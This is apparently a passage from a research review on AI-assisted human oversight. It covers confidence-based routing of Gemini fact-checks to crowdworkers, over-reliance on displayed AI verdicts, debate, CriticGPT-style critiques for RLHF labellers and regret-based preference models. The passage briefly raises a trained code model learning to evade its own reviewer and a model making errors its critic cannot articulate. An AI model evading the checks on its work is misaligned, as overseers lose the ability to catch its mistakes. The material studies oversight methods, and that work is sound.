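The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to a realistic mix of users' questions in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical example is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," from an answer about why lakes turn green, where "these elements" are phosphorus and nitrogen. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the ground truth. The researchers dropped a sentence if any of the three thought it contained nothing to check.

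The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model several generations old, which the team trained on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim, and keeps searching until it has enough.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, word for word, with links to their sources.
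4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim and gives a verdict on each.
5. It rates the whole sentence accurate only if every claim is accurate.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 runs return "accurate", the AI's answer is "accurate" with 61% confidence. With only two possible verdicts, confidence cannot fall below 50%. The confidence scores matched how often the AI was right fairly well on these sentences.

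The crowdworkers could search the web in every condition, so "unaided" means without the AI checker. They could also answer that they could not confidently assess a sentence, which the researchers scored as an error. Some of a display's benefit could therefore come from people abstaining less often.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

In the first wave, 475 crowdworkers rated the sentences unaided, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, so a project that could use only one would choose the AI.

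Jain and colleagues combined them instead. Where the AI's confidence was above 0.62, they kept its verdict. Where it was 0.62 or below, they used the majority vote of the people. This rule sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. The figures in the middle row below follow from the other two rows:

| | AI | People (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% |
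| 1,638 with confidence above 0.62 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 280 with confidence of 0.62 or below | 60.5% | 71.3% |

Sentences that made the AI uncertain were harder for people too, but not by nearly as much. The AI's accuracy drops by about 32 points between the second row and the third, and people's by only 11. Taking the better source in each row gives

0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% = 89.3%

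which is significantly better than the AI alone (p = 0.012). The gain amounts to about 30 more sentences judged correctly.

Under this rule, more than half of the AI's mistakes never reached a person. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and its confidence was above 0.62 on roughly 125 of them. Even if people had judged all 280 routed sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been about 93.5%. A higher threshold would send people more of the AI's errors, but also many more correct verdicts that they might overturn.

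The researchers also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, as they acknowledge. They picked 0.62 because it was among the values that gave the highest accuracy, which makes the result look better than it should. The exact value was not critical, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 would have beaten the AI. Similar thresholds also worked best when the team later collected new human ratings, but these were for the same sentences, with the same AI verdicts. The threshold has not been tested on other sentences.

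### Ten conditions

The second wave tested whether the checker could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. This was far from certain, because on those sentences the helper was less accurate than the people it was meant to help. The researchers divided the checker's output into parts and showed different combinations to different people:

- **Search results** are the AI's queries, with links and short extracts.
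- **Evidence** is the AI's selection of quotations from those results. People who saw evidence could always see the search results as well.
- **Reasoning** lists the claims in the sentence and explains how the evidence bears on each.
- **Verdicts** are the AI's ratings of the sentence and, where the display includes reasoning, of each claim.
- **Confidence** appears as a word and a percentage, such as "low (60%)".

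A ninth display, which the researchers call debate, showed two full sets of output side by side, without confidence scores. One set contained an argument that the sentence was accurate, and the other an argument that it was not.

Each condition had its own participants and 256 hours of paid rating time. Everyone with AI help read warnings that it could be misleading. The table gives results for the 280 routed sentences, based on individual ratings and not majority votes. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from unaided people:

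| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no significant difference) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No significant difference |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No significant difference |
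| Overall verdict | Better | No significant difference |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Debate | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Only search results with evidence made people significantly more accurate overall, at 73.3%. One figure caption in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, which would make the gain four points. The appendix gives 67.3%, and the accuracies in the table support the lower number. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so:

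Unaided: 0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% = 67.4%

With evidence: 0.605 × 79.3% + 0.395 × 64.0% = 73.3%

The second result matches the published total exactly, and the first matches 67.3% to within rounding, so the 69.3% is probably an error and the gain was about six points.

### What verdicts add and what they cost

When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts but no confidence score, they were right 69.8% of the time overall. They were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, which implies only about 45% when it was wrong. That is about 16 points lower than people without help, so they clearly relied on the AI too much.

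Accuracy can also be converted into the number of AI verdicts that one person would change for better or worse across the 280 sentences:

| | AI errors corrected | Correct AI verdicts overturned | Net gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 68 | 49 | 19 |
| Search results and evidence | 71 | 35 | 36 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 50 | 24 | 26 |

Showing people evidence improved accuracy almost entirely because they rejected fewer correct verdicts. They caught barely any more of the AI's errors. The evidence therefore makes labels better on average, but it helps very little if a developer keeps people in the process to find the AI's mistakes. When reasoning and verdicts were added to the evidence, people rejected even fewer correct verdicts but caught 21 fewer errors.

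The best display for accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If people behave as they did here, adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence gives higher accuracy than evidence alone once the AI is right on more than about 74% of the items. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences but only 60.5% of those routed to people, so the best display for the whole dataset may be the wrong one for the sentences people see. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays overtook evidence alone where the AI was more confident, but this was of little practical use because the AI alone was more accurate there than people with any display. The team later tried varying the display with the AI's confidence, which did no better than using one display throughout.

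A low confidence score apparently does not stop people from following the AI's verdict either. Every routed sentence had a score between 50% and 62%, and participants had read that they could treat the score as the likelihood that the verdict was right, so anyone who took it literally would have known that the AI was not much better than a coin toss. But where the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence still did significantly worse than unaided people. They were right on roughly 53% of those sentences, judging by the regression.

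Showing people the AI's reasoning without its verdict may still mislead them. When the AI was wrong, the two displays with reasoning but no verdict and the one with only a verdict all led to lower accuracy than no help. The losses were roughly four to eight points, and the largest just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Reasoning that goes through each claim and cites evidence against it reveals the conclusion, as GPT-3.5's explanations did when Bertaglia and colleagues hid its verdicts on Instagram posts.

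Evidence can also favour a verdict, though less openly. The researchers picked the run to display from those that agreed with the AI's majority verdict, and the checker's format required each quotation to support its reasoning. People who saw only the evidence therefore read quotations that the AI had used to reach its answer. They could also open the full search results and look for what the AI had left out, which may be one reason the selection did less harm than a stated verdict.

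### Two opposed arguments

Researchers have long proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges, on the theory that a false argument is easier to see through when an opponent points out its flaws. Here, people who saw the debate were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the debate had no significant effect either where the AI was right or where it was wrong.

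Participants may have ignored the debate, which contained twice as much text as the next longest display. Nobody had trained the model to argue for an assigned side, and the debate included no rebuttals to expose mistakes in either argument. This was a weak version of debate, so its failure is only weak evidence about how a better one would perform.

The setting was also unfavourable to debate. According to Jain and colleagues, debate has worked in earlier studies mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text the judge could not read. But the fact-checkers in their study could look everything up.

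*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reported more success with debate, using contested claims about Covid-19. People who judged the claims with the help of a debate did 10% better overall than people advised by a single AI, and those with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic improved the most. But a single adviser in this kind of experiment typically argues for the wrong side half the time, so it is easier to outperform than an unaided person with a search engine. The Google DeepMind result is consistent with this, since showing people two opposed outputs avoided the over-reliance that came with showing one but didn't help them find the right answer.

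### Testing the benefit of evidence

The case for evidence rests on one significant result (p = 0.023) among nine comparisons with unaided people. If none of the nine displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would reach a p-value that low about 19% of the time. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by nine, which gives 0.21, well short of significance. This correction is somewhat too strict because the comparisons all used the same unaided group and so were not independent, but the result is still much weaker than it first appears.

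The harm from verdicts is better established. When the AI was wrong, the losses from the two displays that combined evidence, reasoning and verdicts had p-values below 0.001 and remain significant after the same correction. The loss from showing only a verdict and its confidence (p = 0.042) is no longer significant after that correction.

In a direct comparison, people who saw evidence alone were significantly more accurate overall than those who saw the debate or a verdict with confidence, but not significantly more accurate than those who saw any of the other six displays. The experiment gives good reason to worry about full displays where the AI is often wrong, but weaker reason to think that evidence alone is the best choice.

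Evidence could still do harm when the AI is wrong, even though the study found no significant difference. On sentences where the AI was wrong, people with evidence scored 64.0% and unaided people 61.5%. Judging by the standard errors of similar comparisons in the study, the data are compatible with evidence lowering accuracy by five or six points. The uncertainty may be larger still, because the statistical model allows for differences between people but not between sentences, and only about 110 of the routed sentences had a wrong AI verdict.

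Jain and colleagues raise another problem with how they defined over-reliance. They counted the AI as wrong when its final verdict was wrong, even if the evidence it had found was sound. An AI checker can find the right quotation and then misread it, and a person who sees only the quotation may well get the answer right. Suppose the evidence was sound for half of the wrong verdicts and raised people's accuracy there from 61.5% to 75%, while for the other half it was misleading and lowered accuracy to 53%. The average would be 64%, the same as in the experiment, and the display would look harmless although bad evidence had misled many people. To rule this out, someone would have to rate the evidence itself, sentence by sentence, and compare people's accuracy on good and bad evidence.

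### The repeat run and the 91.3% result

The team then ran the evidence display again with more rating time (375 hours), to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. Each sentence received 6.4 on average. On the 280 routed sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 84.5%. Using that vote for the routed sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest brought overall accuracy to 91.3%:

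| | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on the routed sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with evidence-assisted people on the routed sentences | 91.3% |

The last figure is close to the 93.5% limit that the threshold imposes. This is a rare case of people and AI together outperforming either alone on a realistic task where the AI is stronger than people. The advantage over routing to unaided people is also statistically significant (p = 0.001).

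That p-value shows that the two sets of labels differ in accuracy, but not that the evidence caused the difference. The unaided ratings came from the first wave. The repeat run was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its participants may have had practice that the first group lacked. The repeat run had no unaided group. When the team later recruited one from the same experienced pool, its members were right on 74.1% of the routed sentences, one percentage point below the people who were given evidence in the repeat run.

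The number of votes also matters, since a majority vote among six people is usually more accurate than one among three. In their later study of safety tasks, which Jain also led, Shi and colleagues found this problem in one set of factual questions. Leftover ratings from an earlier stage had given the unaided group about 7.3 votes per question, compared with about 3.2 in the assisted groups. The extra votes reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed them. In the fact-checking study the imbalance was smaller, at 6.4 votes with evidence and 5.5 without, but it favoured the assisted group.

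### People who had practised

A third wave compared the conditions more fairly. The researchers ran an unaided condition and three displays at the same time, on all 1,918 sentences, with the same number of votes per sentence in each condition (3.6 on average). Anyone from the earlier waves could take part, and some participants had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

Unaided people had become much better. Individual accuracy on the whole set was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the routed sentences it was 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second. (How much the majority vote improved is unclear, because the paper gives the first wave's score as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.) The displays no longer helped:

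| What people saw | Individuals on the 280 routed sentences | Routed combination, all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | No significant difference | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | No significant difference | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 70.0% (worse) | 88.9% |

Routing still worked, since every combination beat the AI's 87.7%. Evidence improved the routing result by 0.2 points, or about four sentences. Showing everything the checker produced, which a designer might do by default, made people significantly worse at checking (p = 0.004). The team also tried other thresholds, but people did not do appreciably better with any display than they did unaided.

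Jain and colleagues conclude that the value of assistance changes as people gain skill. An assistant that finds good sources is most useful to someone who doesn't yet know how to search for them. Once people can do this themselves, the same display helps them little, but a wrong verdict can still mislead them.

Practice is a plausible explanation but not the only one. The people who returned may have been more capable or motivated, so the group could have improved without any individual learning much. Participants could also join more than one condition. Someone who had spent an hour reading the AI's evidence might have learned better search habits and then used them in the unaided condition. That would raise unaided performance and make the assistance look useless. A study could separate these possibilities by following the same people over several weeks and never showing some of them the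 assistant.

The team also tested whether money would make people more careful. Participants in three extra conditions could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, a far stronger incentive than the one-in-ten chance of £0.75 in the emissions experiment. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three conditions. Unaided people's accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was barely significant (p = 0.049). People who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts remained just as prone to follow the AI's mistakes, so their over-reliance was probably not due to laziness that better pay could fix.

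When offered a bonus, people who saw evidence scored 72.4% and unaided people scored 68.9%, which was not a significant difference. Across the three comparisons, people who saw evidence scored significantly higher than a comparable unaided group only among less practised people on ordinary pay, not among those offered a bonus or those with more experience.

All nine displays also made people slower than when they worked unaided. Search results alone slowed them the most, perhaps because people read them more carefully when they had nothing else to use. Evidence also made the task much longer. A project with a fixed budget could use the same hours to collect more unaided ratings, and in the first wave, taking a majority vote instead of a single rating raised accuracy by 5.5 points. The study did not directly compare these two uses of time.

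### Routing on other tasks

Routing by confidence works only if people are more accurate than the AI on some group of items and the AI's confidence can be used to identify that group. Both conditions held for the Gemini sentences, but follow-up work suggests that this is unusual.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions that tested factual and specialist knowledge, the reading of long documents, and the detection of deception. They compared more than 420 crowdworkers with GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. Unlike the Google DeepMind team, they set the routing thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another. On 952 test questions, the AI scored 68.9%, the crowdworkers' majority vote 49.9%, and the best routed combination 69.3%. The combination got about four more questions right than the AI alone,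 a difference the study was far too small to distinguish from chance.

People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so there was less to gain. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Routing failed on these tasks, though it might have been most useful there because they were among the few where people and the AI tended to make different mistakes.

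Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. One display gave the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. It raised people's accuracy on 122 such questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The researchers describe this as over-reliance, but even where the AI was wrong, people did no worse with the display than alone. The result is closer to the pattern for evidence in the fact-checking study, where most of the benefit came from accepting correct answers.

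Another method split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those on which the AI was unsure. The DeepMind checker begins similarly, which makes sense for fact-checking because a sentence is accurate exactly when all its claims are. Deception is harder to split into smaller questions. Given a conversation in which an AI might be acting suspiciously, the model produced questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and none about the AI's behaviour. People's accuracy on the deception tasks did not improve.

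Shi and colleagues had more to gain from routing, because people and the AI were about equally accurate on their tasks. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it, would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the AI alone to 78.0%. But confidence scores did not identify the cases where switching sources would have helped. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human condition. Even with the best routing rule for each combination chosen in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

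Proposed answers can make people much less accurate when no evidence supports them. In one of their comparisons, on 300 factual questions that normally require a web search, people who saw three candidate answers with short rationales were 26.3 points less accurate than unaided people. The AI that wrote the candidates had no search tool, so people were choosing among its guesses from memory. The comparison is observational, like the others in that study, but differences between the groups alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

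Shi and colleagues say that showing evidence without a verdict is a promising starting point, though they did not test it. They want future trials to include answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence. In the fact-checking study, these were the roughly 125 errors that the routing rule never sent to anyone.

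## Model-written critiques for people who grade answers

Labellers who grade chatbot answers for RLHF judge whole summaries or programs, which may have several faults or none, whereas fact-checkers judge single sentences as accurate or inaccurate. To help these labellers, a developer can have a second model, called a critic, list the answer's faults, often attaching each comment to the passage it concerns. The labeller reads this critique before grading the answer. Unlike an explanation of a suggested label, a critique needn't propose a grade, though a long list of faults suggests a low one.

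Model-written critiques are meant to help labellers because confirming a fault should be easier than finding it. Someone might need an hour to discover that a program fails on an empty list, but only a minute to check a comment pointing this out. But the model can also report faults that don't exist, and the labeller may not know enough to dismiss them. Even a list of real faults can make the labeller's feedback worse if they stop looking for others.

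### Faults in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test at OpenAI, using summaries that answer a question about a text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they trained a language model on critiques that labellers had written. Other labellers then listed the faults they could find in a summary, either without help or with up to eight of the model's critiques on screen. They could adopt a critique with one click and edit it.

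Labellers with critiques found about 50% more faults. In an earlier trial they found 0.74 per summary alone, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. Most of the additional faults were minor, though labellers also found more serious ones. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so they might have been accepting whatever the model wrote. To check this, the researchers included summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, and asked the writer to judge the faults that others reported:

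| | Alone | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid faults per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid faults per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The last row follows from the two above it. The share of valid faults hardly changed, but people reported more faults, so the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%. This check covered only summaries with a known flaw. Critiques could do more damage to the grades of good summaries, which have few real faults to find.

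Critiques also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries, from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and raised the share in which labellers found any fault from 54% to 78%. The lower ratings may be more accurate, or the critiques may have led labellers to give too much weight to minor faults. Saunders and colleagues had no ground truth for the ratings, and they acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer can look just like a sound critique of a poor one.

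### Bugs planted in code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Training a critic is difficult because nobody has a full list of the faults in an ordinary answer, so nobody can be sure what a critique has missed. The researchers dealt with this by planting bugs:

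1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. They compared three model-written critiques with their own description. They rated whether each one mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained invented problems or trivial complaints, and how good it was overall.
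4. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to score highly on it.

The human critiques came from the contractors who label ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. (The paper charts the rates of caught bugs and invented problems but doesn't state the percentages.) Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time.

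CriticGPT had an advantage on the planted bugs because it had trained on bugs of the same kind. For the natural bugs, the researchers used only ones that a labeller had already spotted, which gave people an advantage. Neither test included natural bugs that people overlook, which are the ones a critic is most needed for.

McAleese's team also gave some reviewers CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. These reviewers often kept or deleted a comment, and less often added one. Their critiques covered serious problems much more fully than those of people working alone, but no more fully than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of people working alone. The reviewers therefore helped mainly by removing bad comments. This had no clear effect on overall quality, since judges preferred the joint critiques to unaided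 human ones 60% of the time, about the same as for CriticGPT alone.

In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a labeller had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, McAleese and colleagues showed its critique to a person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second labellers reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT clearly found mistakes that the first labellers had missed, but the comparison exaggerates how much it helps a person grade. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some people may have accepted its critique without checking it.

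### Thoroughness and false alarms

A critic can catch more bugs by making more comments, but more of the comments will then be wrong. CriticGPT's developers controlled this with a search that produced 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + bonus × number of comments

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The developers did not know which setting would be best for RLHF.

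Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of showing a comment:

Value = P(right) × benefit of catching the bug − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a critic has four possible comments on a program, with a 90%, 60%, 30% and 15% chance of being right. Catching a real bug is worth 60 minutes of someone's time, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes.

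| Comments shown | Real bugs (expected) | False alarms (expected) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 48 minutes |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 75 minutes |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 81 minutes |
| 4 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 76.5 minutes |

The fourth comment finds a few more bugs but wastes more time than it saves, assuming the reader recognises a false alarm after checking it. If readers sometimes believe false alarms and mark down good programs, the average false alarm might be as harmful as losing 40 minutes instead of ten, and the critic should stop after two comments.

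OpenAI chose to let its later code reviewers miss some bugs so that they would raise fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms in automatic checks during training in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. A critic for RLHF labellers falls between these two uses because the labellers' grades are used in training, but a person has to read every comment and may believe the wrong ones.

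### Where people look

Saunders's and McAleese's teams counted the faults that people reported, but not the parts of the answer they stopped examining. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, looked at both. Twenty-nine developers reviewed short programs containing planted problems, either from scratch or starting from a review by GPT-4. There were 24 reviews of each kind:

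| | From scratch | Starting from GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 |

GPT-4's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who started from these reviews found few others. They kept about seven of GPT-4's points per review and added fewer than five of their own, compared with nearly eight when they worked alone. The additional problems in their reports were mostly minor. Starting from GPT-4's reviews didn't save them time or make them more confident.

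The matching medians make the finding that GPT-4's review did not affect whether developers found the planted problems look firmer than it is. For a problem that half of unaided reviewers would find, the study's regression gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 67% for the share who would find it with GPT-4's review. The evidence that the review narrowed the developers' search is more direct, since they commented on about a quarter fewer lines when they had it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, still cites the experiment as a caution against trusting such reviews too much.

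For another 24 reviews, the researchers gave developers a list of all the planted problems and told them an AI had written it. Developers usually kept the whole list, so they will use a good critique. They still saved no time, because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after people have submitted their own, but they did not test this.

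When several labellers read the same critique, their grades can also become more similar. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, this could be chance, but the critique may have led all four to weigh the same issues. As with pre-annotation, closer agreement does not show that the grades are better.

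Results were better in translation grading. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had an AI mark likely errors in a translation before people graded it. Grading quality stayed the same, the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, and the researchers found little sign that people simply followed the AI. The time saved per translation may be smaller than those figures suggest, because the AI was set to catch as many errors as possible, which may have increased the number of marks. More marks would lower the time per mark even if each translation took as long as before.

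### Whether critiques improve preferences

RLHF usually needs a choice between two answers, and finding more faults doesn't guarantee better choices. Suppose one program has a serious bug and another has none. A labeller who can't check the critic's comments picks whichever program the critic leaves unflagged, and guesses if it flags both or neither. If the critic flags a share h of buggy programs and a share f of sound ones, the labeller's accuracy is

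½ + (h − f) / 2

A cautious critic with h = 60% and f = 10% gives 75% accuracy. A more thorough one with h = 80% and f = 40% catches a third more bugs but gives only 70% accuracy.

Both OpenAI teams tested directly whether critiques improve labellers' choices between answers, with disappointing results. Saunders and colleagues began with such comparisons, measuring accuracy against the combined judgement of five unaided people. Critiques written by people significantly improved a single labeller's accuracy. Model-written critiques produced only small gains that could have been due to chance, and the team switched to counting faults because an effect was easier to measure that way.

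McAleese's team gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, where automatic tests had shown which solution worked. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose and could not run the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart. The critic, an early version, had one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs. Critiques may therefore fail on the comparisons where people most need help.

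Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave people multiple-choice exam questions with two AI answers to each. In a further condition, people also saw two AI critiques, each of which compared the answers and reached its own conclusion. The AI was either a small or a large version of Qwen2.5, an open model:

| | Two AI answers | Two AI answers and two critiques |
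|---|---|---|
| Maths, small model | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Maths, large model | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, small model | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, large model | 67.2% | 64.1% |

These percentages are consistent with 64 judgements per condition. If that was the number, the critiques changed the count of right answers by +2, +1, +5 and −2. Wen's team finds the results promising, partly because people usually did better than the AI had at the previous step. But the differences are too small to show that the critiques helped.

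When people wrote both the answers and the critiques, adding critiques raised accuracy on all five tasks, by 1.6 to 8.1 points. Much of this gain came from the extra work. With about the same total effort, a majority vote among people who saw only the answers came within about four points of the accuracy with critiques on every task and tied it on one. Still, human-written critiques helped in both this study and the earlier OpenAI one, so the weak results with model-written critiques may be due to their quality rather than to the practice of showing critiques to graders.

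Newer models write better critiques, at least of code. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use, and that a reviewer that can run code and read the whole project catches more critical bugs with fewer false alarms. GPT-5.1-Codex, a late-2025 model, improved on GPT-5 in both respects. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, although a change doesn't prove the comment was right. Progress may be slower where no one can run a test. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains hand-rated critiques of arguments. Those written by models are disproportionately weak, though this partly depends on how the dataset was assembled.

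Critics have improved, but it is unclear whether people now grade better with their help, because the 2025 experiments with people used older models. Wen's team used Qwen2.5, and *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the web, and half of them also received GPT-4's guidance on how to investigate its claims. The guidance did not help overall, and both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when these were wrong. Repeating such experiments with a current critic would show whether its lower rate of false alarms improves people's choices.

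### Whether critiques improve the trained model

Critiques are meant to lead to a better chatbot, but McAleese and colleagues did not test whether they do. The ideal experiment would collect preferences with and without critiques, train a model on each set and compare the code the two models write. The researchers considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledge that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and consistent errors in the labels may harm training.

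CriticGPT had a bias of this kind. Without the search for longer critiques, it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. People working alone might sometimes catch such errors, but they will miss them more regularly if critiques direct their attention elsewhere, and training will then not discourage the chatbot from making them.

A chatbot could also learn to make mistakes that its critic can't explain. On summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that their model's yes-or-no judgements of whether an answer had a flaw picked out good answers better than its critiques did, so it could apparently detect some problems that it didn't put into words. Grades based on critiques would not penalise those problems. OpenAI's newer code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to evade its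 own checks. They have seen none so far, but their measures are indirect, such as how often developers act on the reviewer's comments (46% of the time for code the model wrote and 53% for code people wrote).

A cheaper experiment could test just whether showing critiques to labellers improves the reward model. Labellers would compare pairs of programs, with critiques for half of the pairs, and researchers would train one reward model on each set of preferences. They could then use automatic tests to check which reward model more often scores the working program higher.

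## Reward figures shown to people who compare behaviours

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a simple driving game instead of a chatbot, but they trained a model on the preferences that assisted labellers gave, which none of the critique experiments did. They showed people figures about two short clips of play, asked which clip was better, and checked what an RLHF algorithm learned from the answers. Unusually, they wanted labellers to choose the way the algorithm assumes people choose.

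### Two rules that link rewards to preferences

RLHF treats a person's preferences as evidence about a reward function that the algorithm can't observe. This function gives each action a number for how much the person values it. The algorithm searches for the reward function that would make the observed choices most probable, so it needs a rule for calculating the probability of each choice from the rewards.

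The usual rule is based on partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during a clip:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(return of A − return of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It gives 0.5 when the two returns are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed a rule based on regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible play from its starting point:

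P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose each move subtracts one point, each coin adds one point and disappears once collected, and reaching the goal adds 50. In two clips, the van starts ten moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 40. In clip A, it drives three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the goal and collects none.

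| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Most it can still earn afterwards | 50 − 13 = 37 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Best possible final total | 36 | 40 |
| Regret | 40 − 36 = 4 | 40 − 40 = 0 |

Under the return rule, a person prefers A with probability σ(−1 + 3) = σ(2), or 0.88. Under the regret rule, the probability is σ(0 − 4) = σ(−4), or 0.02.

Most people who want the van to arrive would choose B. An algorithm that assumes people choose the behaviour with the higher total reward will wrongly take this as evidence that B's moves earned more than A's. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of mismatch, in which the algorithm learns how each move compares with the best one available and treats that comparison as the move's reward. An agent can still perform well using these numbers, but they don't describe what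 the person values.

The difference between the rules matters less for ordinary chatbots, because RLHF usually treats a whole answer as one decision, which makes the two rules largely the same. They differ when a system takes many steps, such as a robot or a language model working through a long task.

### Showing people the figures

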